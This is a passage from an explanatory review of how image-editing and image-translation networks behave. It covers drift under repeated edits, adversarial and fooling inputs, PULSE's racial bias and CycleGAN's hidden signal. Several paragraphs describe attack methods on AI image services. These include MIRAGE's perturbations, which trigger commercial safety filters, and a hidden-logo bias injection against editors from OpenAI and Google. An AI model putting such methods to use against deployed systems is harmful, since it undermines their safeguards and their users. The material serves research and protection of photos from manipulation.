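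In *Agent Banana*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) propose a more specific explanation, which they call prior-induced editing drift. Many editors regenerate the whole picture even when the user asks for a small change. Ye and colleagues suggest that the regions meant to stay the same gradually move towards the textures and styles that the editor tends to produce, although each picture still looks realistic.

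Part of their evidence is an odd trend in peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), a measure of similarity:

$$\mathrm{PSNR} = 20 \log_{10}\!\left(\frac{255}{\text{root-mean-square difference}}\right)$$

The difference is in grey levels, and a higher PSNR means that two pictures are more alike. Ye and colleagues compared the pictures before and after each edit, using only the pixels that had changed least. For several editors the score rose from one edit to the next, although the pictures were becoming less faithful to the original. The one-number example, starting at 200, shows how this can happen:

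| Pass | Value | PSNR against previous pass | PSNR against original |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 180 | 22.1 dB | 22.1 dB |
| 2 | 164 | 24.0 dB | 17.0 dB |
| 3 | 151.2 | 26.0 dB | 14.4 dB |

As the value approaches its attractor, each step gets smaller while the total change grows. Anyone measuring drift should therefore compare each output with both the original and the previous output.

But a rising score doesn't prove that the editor has a preferred style, because a drop in resolution could also raise the score. Ye and colleagues used photographs of about 12 million pixels, and many of the editors reduced their resolution. The first edit would then remove most of the fine detail, leaving less for later edits to remove. Ye and colleagues present their own explanation of the trend as a hypothesis.

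In *ConserveEdit*, Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026) measured drift in Qwen-Image-Edit on 1,053 edits from the MagicBrush data set, which includes a hand-drawn outline of each region to be edited. After one call, the PSNR outside this region was 12.1 dB, or a typical difference of 63 grey levels. When they fed outputs back in, using 3.4 calls on average, the PSNR fell to 9.9 dB, or 82 levels. Similarity to the correct result, measured by the image model DINOv2, fell from 0.666 to 0.485.

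Much of the change after one call seems to come from the size of the pictures, which Jiang and colleagues had resized to 512 by 512 pixels. When they repeated the single call on a subset of 160 edits at 1,024 by 1,024, the editor's preferred size, the PSNR rose from 12.2 to 22.3 dB, which lowers the typical difference from 63 levels to 20. The editor also sometimes zoomed in on the scene, which increases the pixel difference. *Mitigating Content Shift and Hallucination in GenAI Image Editing via Structural Refinement* (2026) similarly found that a generated edit was visibly misaligned with its input after a single pass.

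### Compression or the editing model?

Many editors work on a compressed version of the picture, called a latent. An encoder makes the latent, a diffusion transformer edits it, and a decoder turns the result back into a picture. Feeding an output back in therefore repeats both the compression and the editing, and either could cause drift.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do DiT Editors Drift?*, separated the two. If z is the latent and T is the transformer, the change over one full pass is

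$$\mathrm{Enc}(\mathrm{Dec}(T(z))) - z = \big[T(z) - z\big] + \big[\mathrm{Enc}(\mathrm{Dec}(T(z))) - T(z)\big]$$

The first bracket is the change from the transformer, and the second is the change from decoding and re-encoding. Wang and colleagues used instructions such as "keep the image unchanged", for which the total should be zero. They ran ten passes through the transformer alone and ten through the encoder and decoder alone, in FLUX.2 and a version of Stable Diffusion 3. The transformer caused more of the drift in broad features such as colour and overall structure, while the encoder and decoder had more effect on fine detail.

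They also ran four complete editors for ten passes on 120 photographs and illustrations. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average pixel difference from the original was 0.14 for FLUX.2, 0.18 for Seedream 4.0, 0.22 for Qwen Image 2.0 and 0.46 for the Stable Diffusion 3 editor. Removing the repeated decoding and encoding from FLUX.2 lowered its average from 0.138 to 0.105, so about three quarters of the difference remained.

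Wang and colleagues couldn't examine the internals of Qwen and Seedream in this way, so they added compression by passing each output through a separate encoder and decoder. If compression were the main cause of the drift, this should have made it clearly worse. But Qwen's average difference fell slightly, from 0.22 to 0.20, and Seedream's rose from 0.18 to 0.20. The separate encoder may not behave like the editors' own, but the result agrees with the FLUX.2 test.

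Their claim that broad features account for most of the drift is less well supported. They held the average and spread of the latent's broad features close to those of earlier passes, which lowered FLUX.2's pixel difference from 0.105 to 0.073. Doing the same for fine detail lowered it only to 0.100. But the gap was smaller on LPIPS, which is closer to how people judge similarity. Correcting broad features lowered the LPIPS difference from 0.32 to 0.26, and correcting fine detail lowered it to 0.28. Fine detail therefore seems to matter more than we would conclude from the pixel difference alone.

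An instruction to change nothing might itself confuse an editor. Wang and colleagues' second test helps to check this by alternating opposite instructions, such as adding a red hat and then removing it. After ten passes, FLUX.2's average difference was 0.17, compared with 0.14 when it was told to change nothing, so the drift isn't limited to that instruction.

### Testing for a learned preference

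The transformer could cause most of the drift without having a preferred style, because it regenerates the picture from random noise, and random errors can accumulate without favouring any direction. Independent errors of 2 grey levels per pass add up to about 6 levels after ten passes, while a steady shift of 2 levels per pass adds up to 20. Averaging many chains run from the same picture with different seeds can separate these effects, because it largely cancels the random errors and leaves the steady shift.

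Preventing the editor from replacing the whole picture also stops most drift. Agent Banana edits a cropped part and blends it back in, and ConserveEdit restores the original pixels outside the permitted region. In Jiang and colleagues' tests, restoring those pixels after one call raised similarity to the correct result from 0.67 to 0.85. This confirms that regenerating the whole picture spreads unwanted changes, but it doesn't explain the direction of those changes, because copying the original pixels would block changes from any cause.

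A more direct test for a preferred tone would start from two versions of the same photograph, one with warm colours and one with cool colours. If the editor moves images towards a particular tone, both chains should approach it and the gap between them should shrink. With g(x) = 0.8x + 20, the gap shrinks by a fifth at each pass. If the editor instead brightens everything equally, as with g(x) = x + 2, the gap stays the same until values reach the limit of 255.

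Compression can also shrink differences, for instance by blurring two textures until they look alike, so the user should run both versions through the encoder and decoder alone for the same number of passes, at the editor's preferred size. If the colours converge with several seeds, but only when the transformer is included, a learned preference is the most likely explanation. Users of a commercial editor can't run its encoder separately, but they can check whether the two versions converge and whether restarting with a different seed produces the same colours.

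## How users' inputs differ from adversarial and fooling inputs

In nearly all the tests so far, someone chose an input and then looked at what the network did with it. To make adversarial and fooling inputs, researchers first choose the output they want, usually a mistake, and then have software search for an input that produces it. These inputs can look as strange as anything a user draws, but they support different conclusions.

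### Adversarial inputs

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, started with pictures that a classifier labelled correctly. For each picture x they chose a wrong label l and looked for the smallest change d that would make the classifier f return it:

$$\min_d \lVert d\rVert_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+d)=l, \quad x+d\in[0,1]^m$$

Here ‖d‖₂ is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and m is the number of values in the picture. The last condition keeps every value between 0 and 1. An exact solution is usually out of reach, so the software minimised a weighted sum instead:

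$$c\,|d| + \mathrm{loss}_f(x+d,\,l)$$

The loss is high when the network considers l unlikely. The software tried different weights c until it found a small change that worked.

In the examples shown, AlexNet, a classifier of everyday photographs, labelled every altered picture an ostrich. The typical change across 64 pictures was 0.0065, or 1.7 grey levels out of 255.

Random changes to an input cause far fewer errors than changes found by search. In one network that read handwritten digits, changes found by search, averaging 0.065, made every answer wrong. Random noise of 0.1 caused no errors, and noise of 0.3 caused errors on 4.3% of the digits. Szegedy and colleagues describe adversarial inputs as lying in "pockets" that random sampling around a picture rarely finds.

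Small changes chosen by a search can affect a network's output far more than random changes of the same size. Suppose the score for "ostrich" depends equally strongly on each of n input values, with sensitivity +g for some and −g for others. A search can change each value by ε in whichever direction raises the score, which raises it by ngε in total. Random changes of ±ε mostly cancel, so they typically change the score by only about √n gε. A colour picture of 256 by 256 pixels has 196,608 values, so the search has √n, or about 443, times as much effect. Real sensitivities vary, so this factor is only a rough guide.

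### Fooling inputs

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, used an evolutionary algorithm to make pictures, without trying to stay close to a photograph. The algorithm keeps the highest-scoring picture so far for each class. At each step, it picks one of these pictures, alters it at random and gives the result to the classifier. The new picture replaces the current best for any class in which it scores higher.

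When the algorithm altered individual pixels, the pictures looked like television static, but a digit classifier labelled them as digits with 99.99% confidence after fewer than 50 generations. A classifier trained on 1,000 ImageNet classes was harder to fool. After 20,000 generations its median confidence was 21.59%, although pictures for 45 classes reached 99%. A second version of the algorithm drew with small pattern-making networks, which tend to produce symmetry and repetition. The ImageNet classifier's median confidence in these pictures was 88.11% after 5,000 generations. Gradient ascent, which repeatedly adjusts the pixels to raise the score, also produced fooling images.

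Many of the patterned pictures contained a feature typical of their class. The "baseball" had red stitching on white, and the "remote control" had a grid of buttons. When Nguyen and colleagues erased some of the repeated parts, the classifier's confidence often fell a little. They concluded that it had learned parts and textures more than the overall structure of objects, since the buttons on a real remote control don't repeat indefinitely. Erasing the parts was a behavioural probe of a picture found by search.

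*Adversarial examples for generative models* (Kos, Fischer and Song, 2017) uses "adversarial" only for altered inputs that people still recognise as what they were before. This excludes fooling images, which never looked like anything in particular.

Fooling images have no exact counterpart for image-to-image networks, because these networks return no confidence score. The closest case is a convincing picture made from an unrelated input, such as the sea that Akten's waves network produces from a crumpled cloth. But that network was trained only to make pictures of waves, so its output is weak evidence of whether it can distinguish cloth from water.

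### When the output is a picture

An attacker who can't aim at a wrong label can aim at a ruined picture or a chosen one. The two searches are

$$\text{ruined: } \max_d \lVert G(x+d)-G(x)\rVert \qquad\qquad \text{chosen: } \min_d \lVert G(x+d)-y_{\text{target}}\rVert$$

where no pixel may change by more than ε. The expression on the left is the size of the difference image. A user makes an edit and sees how large the difference image is, whereas the attacker looks for the edit that makes it as large as possible. For very small changes, that edit is the pattern that the Jacobian amplifies most, which Graikos and colleagues looked for in order to understand a network rather than to ruin its pictures.

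Kos and colleagues searched for pictures that people would read as one digit but an autoencoder would rebuild as a different digit they had chosen. One method altered a picture until its latent matched that of a zero. The other compared the rebuilt pictures instead. On photographs of house numbers, the first method produced about 85 convincing zeros in 100 attempts and the second about 5. Someone who tried only the second might have thought the network was hard to attack, so a failed search is weak evidence that no adversarial input exists.

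Kos and colleagues added random noise of the same size to handwritten digits as a control, and the rebuilt pictures hardly changed. Their successful attacks on house numbers are less impressive in 2 of the 12 examples they displayed, where the altered input already looked like a zero, so rebuilding it as a zero was hardly a mistake.

In *Disrupting Deepfakes*, Ruiz, Bargal and Sclaroff (2020) attacked image translation networks to protect photographs of people from manipulation. They counted an output as ruined when it differed from the normal output by more than a threshold at which the distortion was very noticeable. The table gives the share of ruined outputs for ε = 0.05, after searches of one and 20 steps.

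| Network | Task | One step | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarGAN | Changes hair colour, age or gender in faces | 100% | 100% |
| pix2pixHD | Turns label maps into street scenes | 96% | 100% |
| CycleGAN | Turns zebras into horses | 21% | 100% |
| GANimation | Changes facial expressions | 0% | 35% |

Doubling ε to 0.1 raised the last figure to 94%. A crafted map can also make CycleGAN return almost any chosen photograph.

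These searches used the networks' weights, and the attacker also had to know how the picture would be processed before it reached the network. Slightly blurring the input could undo an attack designed without accounting for blur. Patterns found by a search that included the blur still ruined 90% of StarGAN's outputs. The attack also depended on the requested facial expression. Patterns made for that expression ruined 69% of GANimation's outputs, compared with 46% for patterns made for the wrong one. Cycling through all the expressions during the search produced patterns that ruined 76%.

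### Attacks on current image editors

Much of the recent work on image editors has the same protective aim. In image immunization, the owner of a photograph alters it slightly before posting it so that other people's edits fail. The alteration has to work against editing instructions that the owner can't foresee.

Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SPIN*, describe a method for two open editors, InstructPix2Pix and a version of Stable Diffusion 3. Calculating how each pixel affects the finished edit is expensive, because the calculation has to go back through every denoising step. SPIN stops at an early step, adds random noise in K different ways and estimates the finished latent for each. It then solves

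$$\max_{|d_i|\le 8/255}\; \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left(1-\cos(\tilde z_k,\, z_{\text{ref}})\right)$$

- z̃ₖ is the estimated latent for the k-th continuation, starting from the altered photograph.
- z_ref is the latent of the edit that the editor makes from the original photograph.
- cos is 1 when two latents point in the same direction, so the sum grows as the edits move away from the normal one.

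Gu and colleagues tested 500 pictures with six instructions each. They used the same random noise to edit the original and altered versions of each picture, as a careful user would when making a difference image, and compared the results. With the instruction used in the search, the protection succeeded for 90% of pictures on one editor and 94% on the other. With other instructions, the rates were 85% and 91%.

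An altered photograph counted as a success when two AI models agreed that the resulting edit had ignored the instruction or badly damaged the picture. This follows a criticism in *Semantic Mismatch and Perceptual Degradation* (2025), which argues that making the output as different as possible is the wrong goal. If someone asks for a hat and the altered photograph produces a different hat than the original would, the two outputs may differ a lot, but the edit has still worked. Editors also fail on some unaltered pictures, so this success rate needs to be compared with the failure rate on unaltered pictures.

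*Universal Image Immunization against Diffusion-based Image Editing via Semantic Injection* (2026) uses one pattern for many photographs instead of searching for a new one each time. *NullEdit* (2026) targets a chosen output, the original photograph without the requested edit. Someone who unknowingly used a photograph altered this way to test whether an editor can add a hat might conclude that it can't draw hats.

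Patterns made on open editors rarely work on commercial ones. In *MIRAGE*, Nasery, Kumar and colleagues (2026) used four existing methods to make patterns on a small open version of FLUX.2, allowing changes of up to 16 levels out of 255. They then sent 148 altered pictures to GPT-Image-2, Gemini 3.1 Flash Image and Grok's image editor. Between 2% and 14% of the edits failed, depending on the method and service, and some of these may have failed even without the patterns.

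Nasery and colleagues' method alters the photograph so that the service's safety filter refuses the request, which worked for 88.5% to 100% of the pictures. This shows a weakness in the filter but doesn't show what the image model has learned. The filters can also change without notice, and the method's success rate on Grok fluctuated considerably within June 2026.

Some attacks use inputs that an ordinary user might also supply. Sun, Rajan and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Bias Injection Attacks on Image Editing Pipelines via Hidden Cue Amplification*, found that a faint brand logo in a picture can influence which car an image editor adds when the instruction names no brand. They tampered with an image generator so that its pictures contained such cues, then gave the pictures to commercial editors from OpenAI and Google. The whole attack succeeded 48% of the time on average. A user could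 put the same logo in a photograph to learn whether the editor responds to it, but could also try a different logo, a plain smudge and no mark, and report all four results.

### Four points of comparison

| | Adversarial input | Fooling input | User's input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses it | Software, to reach a result fixed in advance | Software, to reach a confident answer | A person, usually before seeing the result |
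| How the search works | Many small steps, usually guided by the network's weights | Evolution or gradient ascent, often from noise or simple patterns | Trial and error, guided by a guess |
| Closeness to ordinary use | Looks ordinary, but contains a pattern that chance would almost never produce | Far from any normal picture | Usually close, though a cat with an eye on its tail is not |
| What it can show | A failure exists within a given distance of a normal picture | The network can be confident without a recognisable object | How the network responds to the kinds of input tried |

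In the third row, "close" can mean close in pixel values or close to what users are likely to enter. An adversarial input may differ from a photograph by only two grey levels per pixel, yet nobody would produce it by drawing or by taking another photograph. Visitors to a cat demo often try sketching a teapot, even though the sketch may differ from every training picture at thousands of pixels.

Attackers also search more than users do. An attacker without the network's weights may need thousands of queries for one picture. Nasery and colleagues put the time for one commercial edit at 15 to 30 seconds, so 1,000 queries would take about four to eight hours. A person who makes 20 drawings in an afternoon is unlikely to find a rare failure. If the network fails on 3 of the 20, failures are probably fairly common for drawings of that kind.

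A single adversarial input disproves the claim that a network never fails on images close to a given photograph. It doesn't show how often the network fails in ordinary use, because a search for failures would find one whether they were common or extremely rare. Users can estimate that frequency from their own trials, but only if they keep the dull results as well as the striking ones.

### How selection fills a gallery

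Users can fill a gallery with failures even when a network's failure rate is low, as with the pictures that people shared from ChatGPT. If a network fails on 2% of sketches, a user who tries 500 gets about 10 failures. A visitor who sees only those 10 curated examples can't distinguish this network from one that fails on 20% of sketches and whose user stopped after 50.

The other 490 results make it possible to estimate the failure rate. Ten failures in 500 trials are consistent with a true rate of roughly 1% to 4%, while zero failures would have made a rate above 0.6% unlikely. Either estimate applies only to sketches like the ones tried, so a user who mostly drew cats with extra eyes would learn little about how often the network fails on ordinary cats.

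Repeated runs allow another kind of selection. If every run has an independent 2% chance of failing, and the user runs each sketch with ten seeds and keeps the oddest picture, the share of sketches that appear to fail is

$$1-0.98^{10} \approx 18\%$$

Wiedemer and colleagues make the same kind of selection in the opposite direction when they score Veo 3 on the best of ten attempts. Users may also remember mainly the outputs that fit their guess, so it helps if the software saves every output automatically.

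Inputs found by search can be curated too. Szegedy and colleagues state that they chose the AlexNet pictures they show strictly at random, with no selection afterwards. Nguyen and colleagues selected the fooling images in one of their figures for diversity, and those images have an average confidence of 99.12%, well above the median of 88.11% they report for all classes. Kos and colleagues note that an attacker who needs only one success can pick the best result by hand. This is sensible for an attacker, but results picked this way are a poor measure of how often the attack works.

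### Do adversarial inputs reveal what a network has learned?

The comparison so far may suggest that adversarial inputs show only freak errors. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that they exploit real regularities in the training pictures. In their terms, a feature f is any number calculated from a picture. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label, and robustly useful if it still does after the worst allowed change δ:

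$$\text{useful: } \mathbb{E}[\,y f(x)\,] \ge \rho > 0 \qquad\qquad \text{robustly useful: } \mathbb{E}\big[\min_{\delta}\, y f(x+\delta)\big] \ge \gamma > 0$$

The shape of a cat's ears probably passes both tests. A faint texture common to cat photographs might pass only the first, because a tiny change can remove or reverse it. Ilyas and colleagues call such features non-robust.

To find out whether these features carry real information, they made a training set that looks wrongly labelled. For example, they would alter a photograph of a dog imperceptibly until a classifier classified it as a cat, then label it "cat". In one version, they chose the new label at random. In another, every class had a fixed wrong label, so all the dogs might become "cats". They trained a new network on these pictures alone and tested it on normal photographs with correct labels.

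| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Normal photographs and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered photographs, random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered photographs, fixed wrong labels | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The last row is the most surprising. Someone who learned from those pictures by eye would label every normal photograph wrong, calling dogs cats, for example. The network was right on 43.7% of the CIFAR-10 photographs, compared with 10% for guessing among the ten classes. It must have learned something about real cats from the faint patterns added to the dogs. This could explain why an adversarial input made for one network often misleads another, since both may have learned the same patterns.

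Ilyas and colleagues accept that some adversarial inputs may have other causes, and *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) disputes their interpretation. People may also recognize the patterns to some extent. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) discusses experiments in which people agreed with a machine's labels for adversarial images more often than expected by chance.

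Akhtar, Jalwana and colleagues (2021), in *Attack to Fool and Explain Deep Networks*, used an attack to explain classifiers. They searched for one pattern that pushed many different pictures towards the same label, so that it would depend more on the classifier than on any one picture. Shapes typical of the class appeared in the pattern. With classifiers trained to resist attacks, they used similar searches to fill gaps in pictures and to let people edit pictures interactively.

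All these experiments used classifiers, but the argument may also apply to image-to-image networks. Whether a cat generator produces striped or plain fur might depend partly on a faint texture in the input that no user could see or draw. Users would never discover this by drawing, but a search might reveal it. Users' probes therefore cover only the part of a network's learned semantics that people can think of and draw.

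### Users who search for failures

Users and attackers also differ only in degree. Someone who keeps redrawing a cat, each time starting from the version that gave the worst result, is carrying out Nguyen and colleagues' evolutionary algorithm by hand. If the user then shows only the last drawing, it proves that a failure exists but doesn't show how common failures are. Saving the earlier drawings helps, but they aren't a fair sample either, because each depends on the failures before it.

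Nguyen and colleagues discuss PicBreeder, a website where visitors used the same kind of pattern-making networks to evolve pictures by choosing the ones they liked. In the examples shown, people could recognise the results, and the classifier's first label was often related to the name the visitor had given the picture. When the researchers selected pictures by the classifier's confidence instead, the pattern-making networks mostly produced images that nobody could recognise. The drawing method alone therefore doesn't explain the fooling images, and the selection rule must matter a great deal.

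Interactive tools can combine a user's choices with an automatic search. In *ADVERSARIAL-PLAYGROUND* (Norton and Qi, 2017), the user picks a handwritten digit, an attack method, its strength and sometimes a wrong label to aim for. The software finds the altered digit and shows it beside the original, with the classifier's scores for both. The user might get the classifier to read a 6 as a 5, then lower the strength until the attack fails. This controlled comparison shows roughly how much that digit can be altered before the classifier mislabels it, even though the user didn't design the change.

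Norton and Qi separately measured how often the search could successfully alter a digit by running two of the search methods on 10,000 test digits. The standard method succeeded on 82% of the digits when it could change at most 15% of the pixels.

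## What an output can hide and what it cannot explain

People who probe a network usually judge its output by looking at it, but this misses much of what is in the output of CycleGAN, a method that learns from unpaired images.

### CycleGAN's hidden signal

CycleGAN trains two translating networks together. If the two collections of images are aerial photographs and street maps, one network, G, turns photographs into maps, and the other, F, turns maps into photographs. The discriminators check only whether the outputs look real, so G could return a convincing map of the wrong town every time and still pass. To prevent this, Zhu, Park and colleagues (2017), in *Unpaired Image-to-Image Translation using Cycle-Consistent Adversarial Networks*, added a cycle loss:

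$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cyc}} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert F(G(x)) - x\rVert_1 + \mathbb{E}\,\lVert G(F(y)) - y\rVert_1$$

The first term compares a photograph x with the result of turning it into a map and back. The second does the same for a map y. In the full objective, the cycle loss has ten times the weight of the adversarial terms.

A map leaves out most of what a photograph shows, so many photographs with different trees and roof colours correspond to the same map. If G produced an ordinary map, F would have to reconstruct the roof colours without any information about them, and its errors would raise the loss.

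Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017), in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, found that training had solved this problem in an unexpected way. Steganography means hiding a message inside something that looks ordinary. They trained a CycleGAN on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 maps, then gave it a new photograph of a white roof with a pattern of black dots. In the resulting map, the roof was solid grey. When F turned that map back into a photograph, the dots reappeared in the right places. They saw similar results with nearly every photograph and with other data sets.

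F received only the map, so the map must have contained the dots in some form. When Chu and colleagues strongly increased the local contrast, a fine texture appeared in areas that had looked blank. Even a very faint texture can hold a lot of information. If G moved each of the 196,608 values in a 256 by 256 pixel map up or down by one grey level, it could store one bit per value, or about 24 kilobytes, roughly the size of a compressed photograph with those dimensions.

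To find out where the information was, Chu and colleagues added random noise z to the maps of 50 photographs and measured how much the reconstructions changed:

$$V = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert F(G(x)+z) - F(G(x))\rVert_1$$

V, the average size of a difference image, almost reached its maximum when the noise had a standard deviation of 3/256, or about three grey levels, which is too faint to see. Saving the map as a JPEG file also destroyed the reconstruction. But smooth noise, which changes neighbouring pixels together, had very little effect on the reconstruction. Most of the information about the photograph was therefore in faint differences between neighbouring pixels. F may also have used the visible map. One could test this by moving a street on the map and checking whether the reconstructed street moves with it.

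Chu and colleagues also made difference images. They pasted a tree onto a field in a photograph x, ran G on both versions, and subtracted one map from the other to get Δ₁. A tree in a different place gave Δ₂. Each tree changed the map far beyond the place where it stood. When they added both differences to the original map, F produced both trees without unexpected artefacts. For changes this small, F is nearly linear:

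$$F(G(x)+\Delta_1+\Delta_2) \approx F(G(x)) + J\Delta_1 + J\Delta_2$$

where J is the Jacobian of F at the original map.

F still produced the tree after Chu and colleagues masked the distant pixels, so it didn't need signals from all over the map. The signal wasn't a general code for "tree" either, because when they added Δ₁ to a completely different map, F didn't always produce a tree and sometimes produced artefacts.

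In a last experiment, they used F's weights to search for a map that F would turn into a photograph of their choice. They could start from virtually any map, and the altered map looked the same as the original. As training went on, the search needed smaller and smaller changes. This makes sense because the cycle loss rewards G and F together for passing information through the map, and a more sensitive F can recover a fainter signal.

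Apart from this search, the tests required only running the two networks and altering the images between them. They revealed a signal that nobody could have found by inspecting the map, since anyone who looked only at the grey roof would have concluded that G had discarded the dots. Saving outputs as JPEG files or ignoring small differences can also easily destroy such a signal before it is measured. The threshold of 15 grey levels that Li and Chu used for image editors would remove a signal of three levels. Pix2pix trains without a cycle loss, so its objective does not reward a signal of this kind.

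### Filtering out the signal

The hidden signal causes problems when researchers use translated images as training data. *Focus on Content not Noise* (Utz, Weise and colleagues, 2023) used CycleGAN to turn drawn masks of cell nuclei into microscope images, to train another network to outline nuclei. In a severe case, only one nucleus was visible in the microscope image, yet F rebuilt the whole input mask almost perfectly. Training on that pair would teach the outlining network to find nuclei where the image shows none. The discriminator probably did little to prevent this, because an image with missing nuclei can look just as realistic.

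Utz and colleagues describe two earlier remedies, both of which disturb the signal before it reaches F. One puts a denoising network between G and F, and the other adds random noise or rounds the pixel values. Their own method uses the discrete cosine transform, which expresses a picture as a sum of wave patterns, from broad to fine. They set the finest half of the patterns to zero. A simpler filter that averages neighbouring pixels shows why this works. If the hidden signal turns a grey area of 200 into 201, 199, 201, 199, averaging each pair gives 200 again and removes the signal, while a boundary between a bright nucleus and a dark background remains.

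The filter applied only to images that entered the cycle loss, and the discriminators still received unfiltered images. Networks trained on the resulting data to outline nuclei had an F1 score, which combines missed and false detections, 5.4 percentage points higher than networks trained on data from an ordinary CycleGAN.

Even with the filter, G's microscope images still differed from the input masks, but the masks that F rebuilt now matched the images, so Utz and colleagues used the rebuilt masks as labels. Training might also move the signal into broader patterns that pass through the filter. Adding smooth noise to the filtered images and measuring the change in the rebuilt masks would help check for this.

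### One white face with several possible causes

CycleGAN's output contained information that people could not see. Even when an output is clear, its cause can be uncertain, as in a dispute over PULSE, a program that makes sharp faces from pixelated ones.

PULSE takes a picture and returns a picture, but it isn't a trained translator. Menon, Damian and colleagues (2020), in *PULSE*, combined a search with StyleGAN, an existing network that makes faces from lists of random numbers. Given a small picture x, the program looks for a list z that satisfies

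$$\lVert S(G(z)) - x\rVert \le \varepsilon$$

where G is StyleGAN, S shrinks a picture, and ε is a small tolerance. It starts from a random z and adjusts it in 100 steps. Many different faces can shrink to the same small picture, and each run returns one of them at most.

In June 2020, a user gave a demo of the program a pixelated photograph of Barack Obama, and it returned the face of a white man. According to The Verge's *What a machine learning tool that turns Obama white can (and can't)* (2020), pictures of Lucy Liu and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez also came back looking white. Denis Malimonov, who programmed the demo, told Vice that it was meant to create a new face, not recover the original. That explains why the face wasn't Obama's, but it doesn't explain why the new face was white.

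PULSE's creators thought the bias was "likely inherited from the dataset" StyleGAN was trained on, though they allowed for other factors. The artist Mario Klingemann blamed the search instead. He got more non-white faces from the same pixelated picture by using the same generator with a different search. Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, wrote that "ML systems are biased when data is biased". Andrey Kurenkov's *Lessons from the PULSE Model and Discussion* (The Gradient, 2020) describes how the researcher Timnit Gebru objected to explaining such bias by data alone. LeCun replied that data wasn't the only source of bias in general, but was clearly the source in this case.

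The picture of the white man fits all of these explanations. Menon and colleagues later examined four possible causes:

| Possible cause | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| PULSE searches only part of StyleGAN's latent space | Searches in differently sized regions | No apparent effect |
| The search fails more often for some groups | 100 photographs per group, with five attempts each | A match for 79% of Black, 83% of white and 90% of Latino faces |
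| The search misses faces that are available | Many random starting points | No apparent effect |
| StyleGAN mostly makes white faces | An earlier count of its outputs | 72.6% white, 13.8% Asian, 10.1% Black |

The second row is poor evidence for a bias towards white faces, since PULSE found matches less often for white faces than for every other group except Black faces. But the test counted only whether PULSE found a match, not whether the match kept the person's apparent race. The third row seems to conflict with Klingemann's result, possibly because Klingemann's search covered more of the latent space. Menon and colleagues point out that a wider search can make StyleGAN reproduce even cats, so finding a face that way doesn't mean StyleGAN would normally make it.

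These tests changed the search but not the training data. Jalal, Karmalkar and colleagues (2021) changed both in *Fairness for Image Generation with Uncertain Sensitive Attributes*. They trained one generator on 20% cats and 80% dogs, and another on the reverse. With each generator, they reconstructed animals from 8-by-8-pixel images using PULSE and a second method called posterior sampling, which picks a possible original at random, choosing more likely ones more often.

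| Generator's training set | Method | Cats rebuilt as dogs | Dogs rebuilt as cats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% cats | PULSE | 101 of 125 (81%) | 10 of 500 (2%) |
| 20% cats | Posterior sampling | 70 of 125 (56%) | 59 of 500 (12%) |
| 80% cats | PULSE | 1 of 500 (0.2%) | 123 of 125 (98%) |
| 80% cats | Posterior sampling | 71 of 500 (14%) | 94 of 125 (75%) |

Reversing the training set reversed the direction of PULSE's errors, and changing the method while keeping the same generator made the errors less one-sided. At least for cats and dogs, then, both the data and the method affected the errors, and both sides of the dispute were partly right.

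### Choosing the likeliest answer

A method can exaggerate an imbalance in the data. Suppose 100 people have photographs that become identical when pixelated. Eighty belong to group A and 20 to group B. A program that always chooses the most likely group returns a face from group A every time, while a program that samples the groups in proportion to their size does so 80% of the time.

| | Choose the likeliest | Sample |
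|---|---|---|
| A's rebuilt as A | 80 of 80 | 64 of 80 |
| B's rebuilt as B | 0 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| Share of outputs from group A | 100% | 80% |
| Correct group overall | 80 | 68 |

Choosing the most likely group gives more correct answers overall but misrepresents everyone in group B. Sampling makes an average of 16 errors in each direction, so the outputs have the same mix of groups as the people. But a member of group B still gets a face from the wrong group 80% of the time, compared with 20% for a member of group A. Jalal and colleagues acknowledge this as a weakness.

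The likeliest answer can be wrong for the minority even when the picture favours it. Suppose 80% of the animals are dogs, and a blurred picture y is twice as probable if the animal is a cat. Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{dog}\mid y) = \frac{0.8 \times 1}{0.8 \times 1 + 0.2 \times 2} = \frac{2}{3}$$

A program that maximises accuracy would still draw a dog. If no blurred picture favours a cat by more than two to one, the program will never draw a cat.

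PULSE doesn't calculate which face is most likely, so this argument is a general reason for such bias, but PULSE's exact results don't follow from it. The evidence from human faces is also less controlled, because Jalal and colleagues used different generators for the two methods in that comparison. A difference between the outputs could come from either the generator or the method.

Deciding which groups to count is also a problem. Jalal and colleagues prove that if pixelation makes South Asian and East Asian faces hard to distinguish, no program can have equal success rates both when people are grouped as white and Asian and when they are grouped as white, South Asian and East Asian. Sampling from the correct probabilities reproduces the mix of groups under any grouping. But if a generator has learned the wrong probabilities, its samples will be biased too.

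Someone with access only to a demo could run the same picture repeatedly with different seeds. If the program samples from the faces that fit the picture, and 80% of those faces are white, it would produce five white faces in a row 33% of the time (0.8⁵) and twenty in a row about 1% of the time. Twenty in a row would be good evidence against an 80% share, but it wouldn't show whether the generator lacks other faces or the search fails to find them.

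### Does a translation network understand objects?

People also disagree about what successful outputs show. In *Mechanisms of Generative Image-to-Image Translation Networks*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2024) trained networks to turn dogs into cats and photographs into paintings, using only an adversarial loss. The cats kept the dogs' poses and eye, nose and ear positions. Chen and colleagues explain that the network preserves features found in both image collections and replaces the rest with features from the target collection. They say a mountain changed shape in one painting because the target paintings had no mountains like it.

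They conclude that "the network does not have a semantic understanding of the image". In their view, what people call content is only what the two collections have in common. This is a reasonable account of which features survive, but it explains little about how the network keeps them. The network could produce the same cat by using an internal variable for a dog's ear to draw a cat's ear in the same place, or by matching shapes and textures without representing ears at all.

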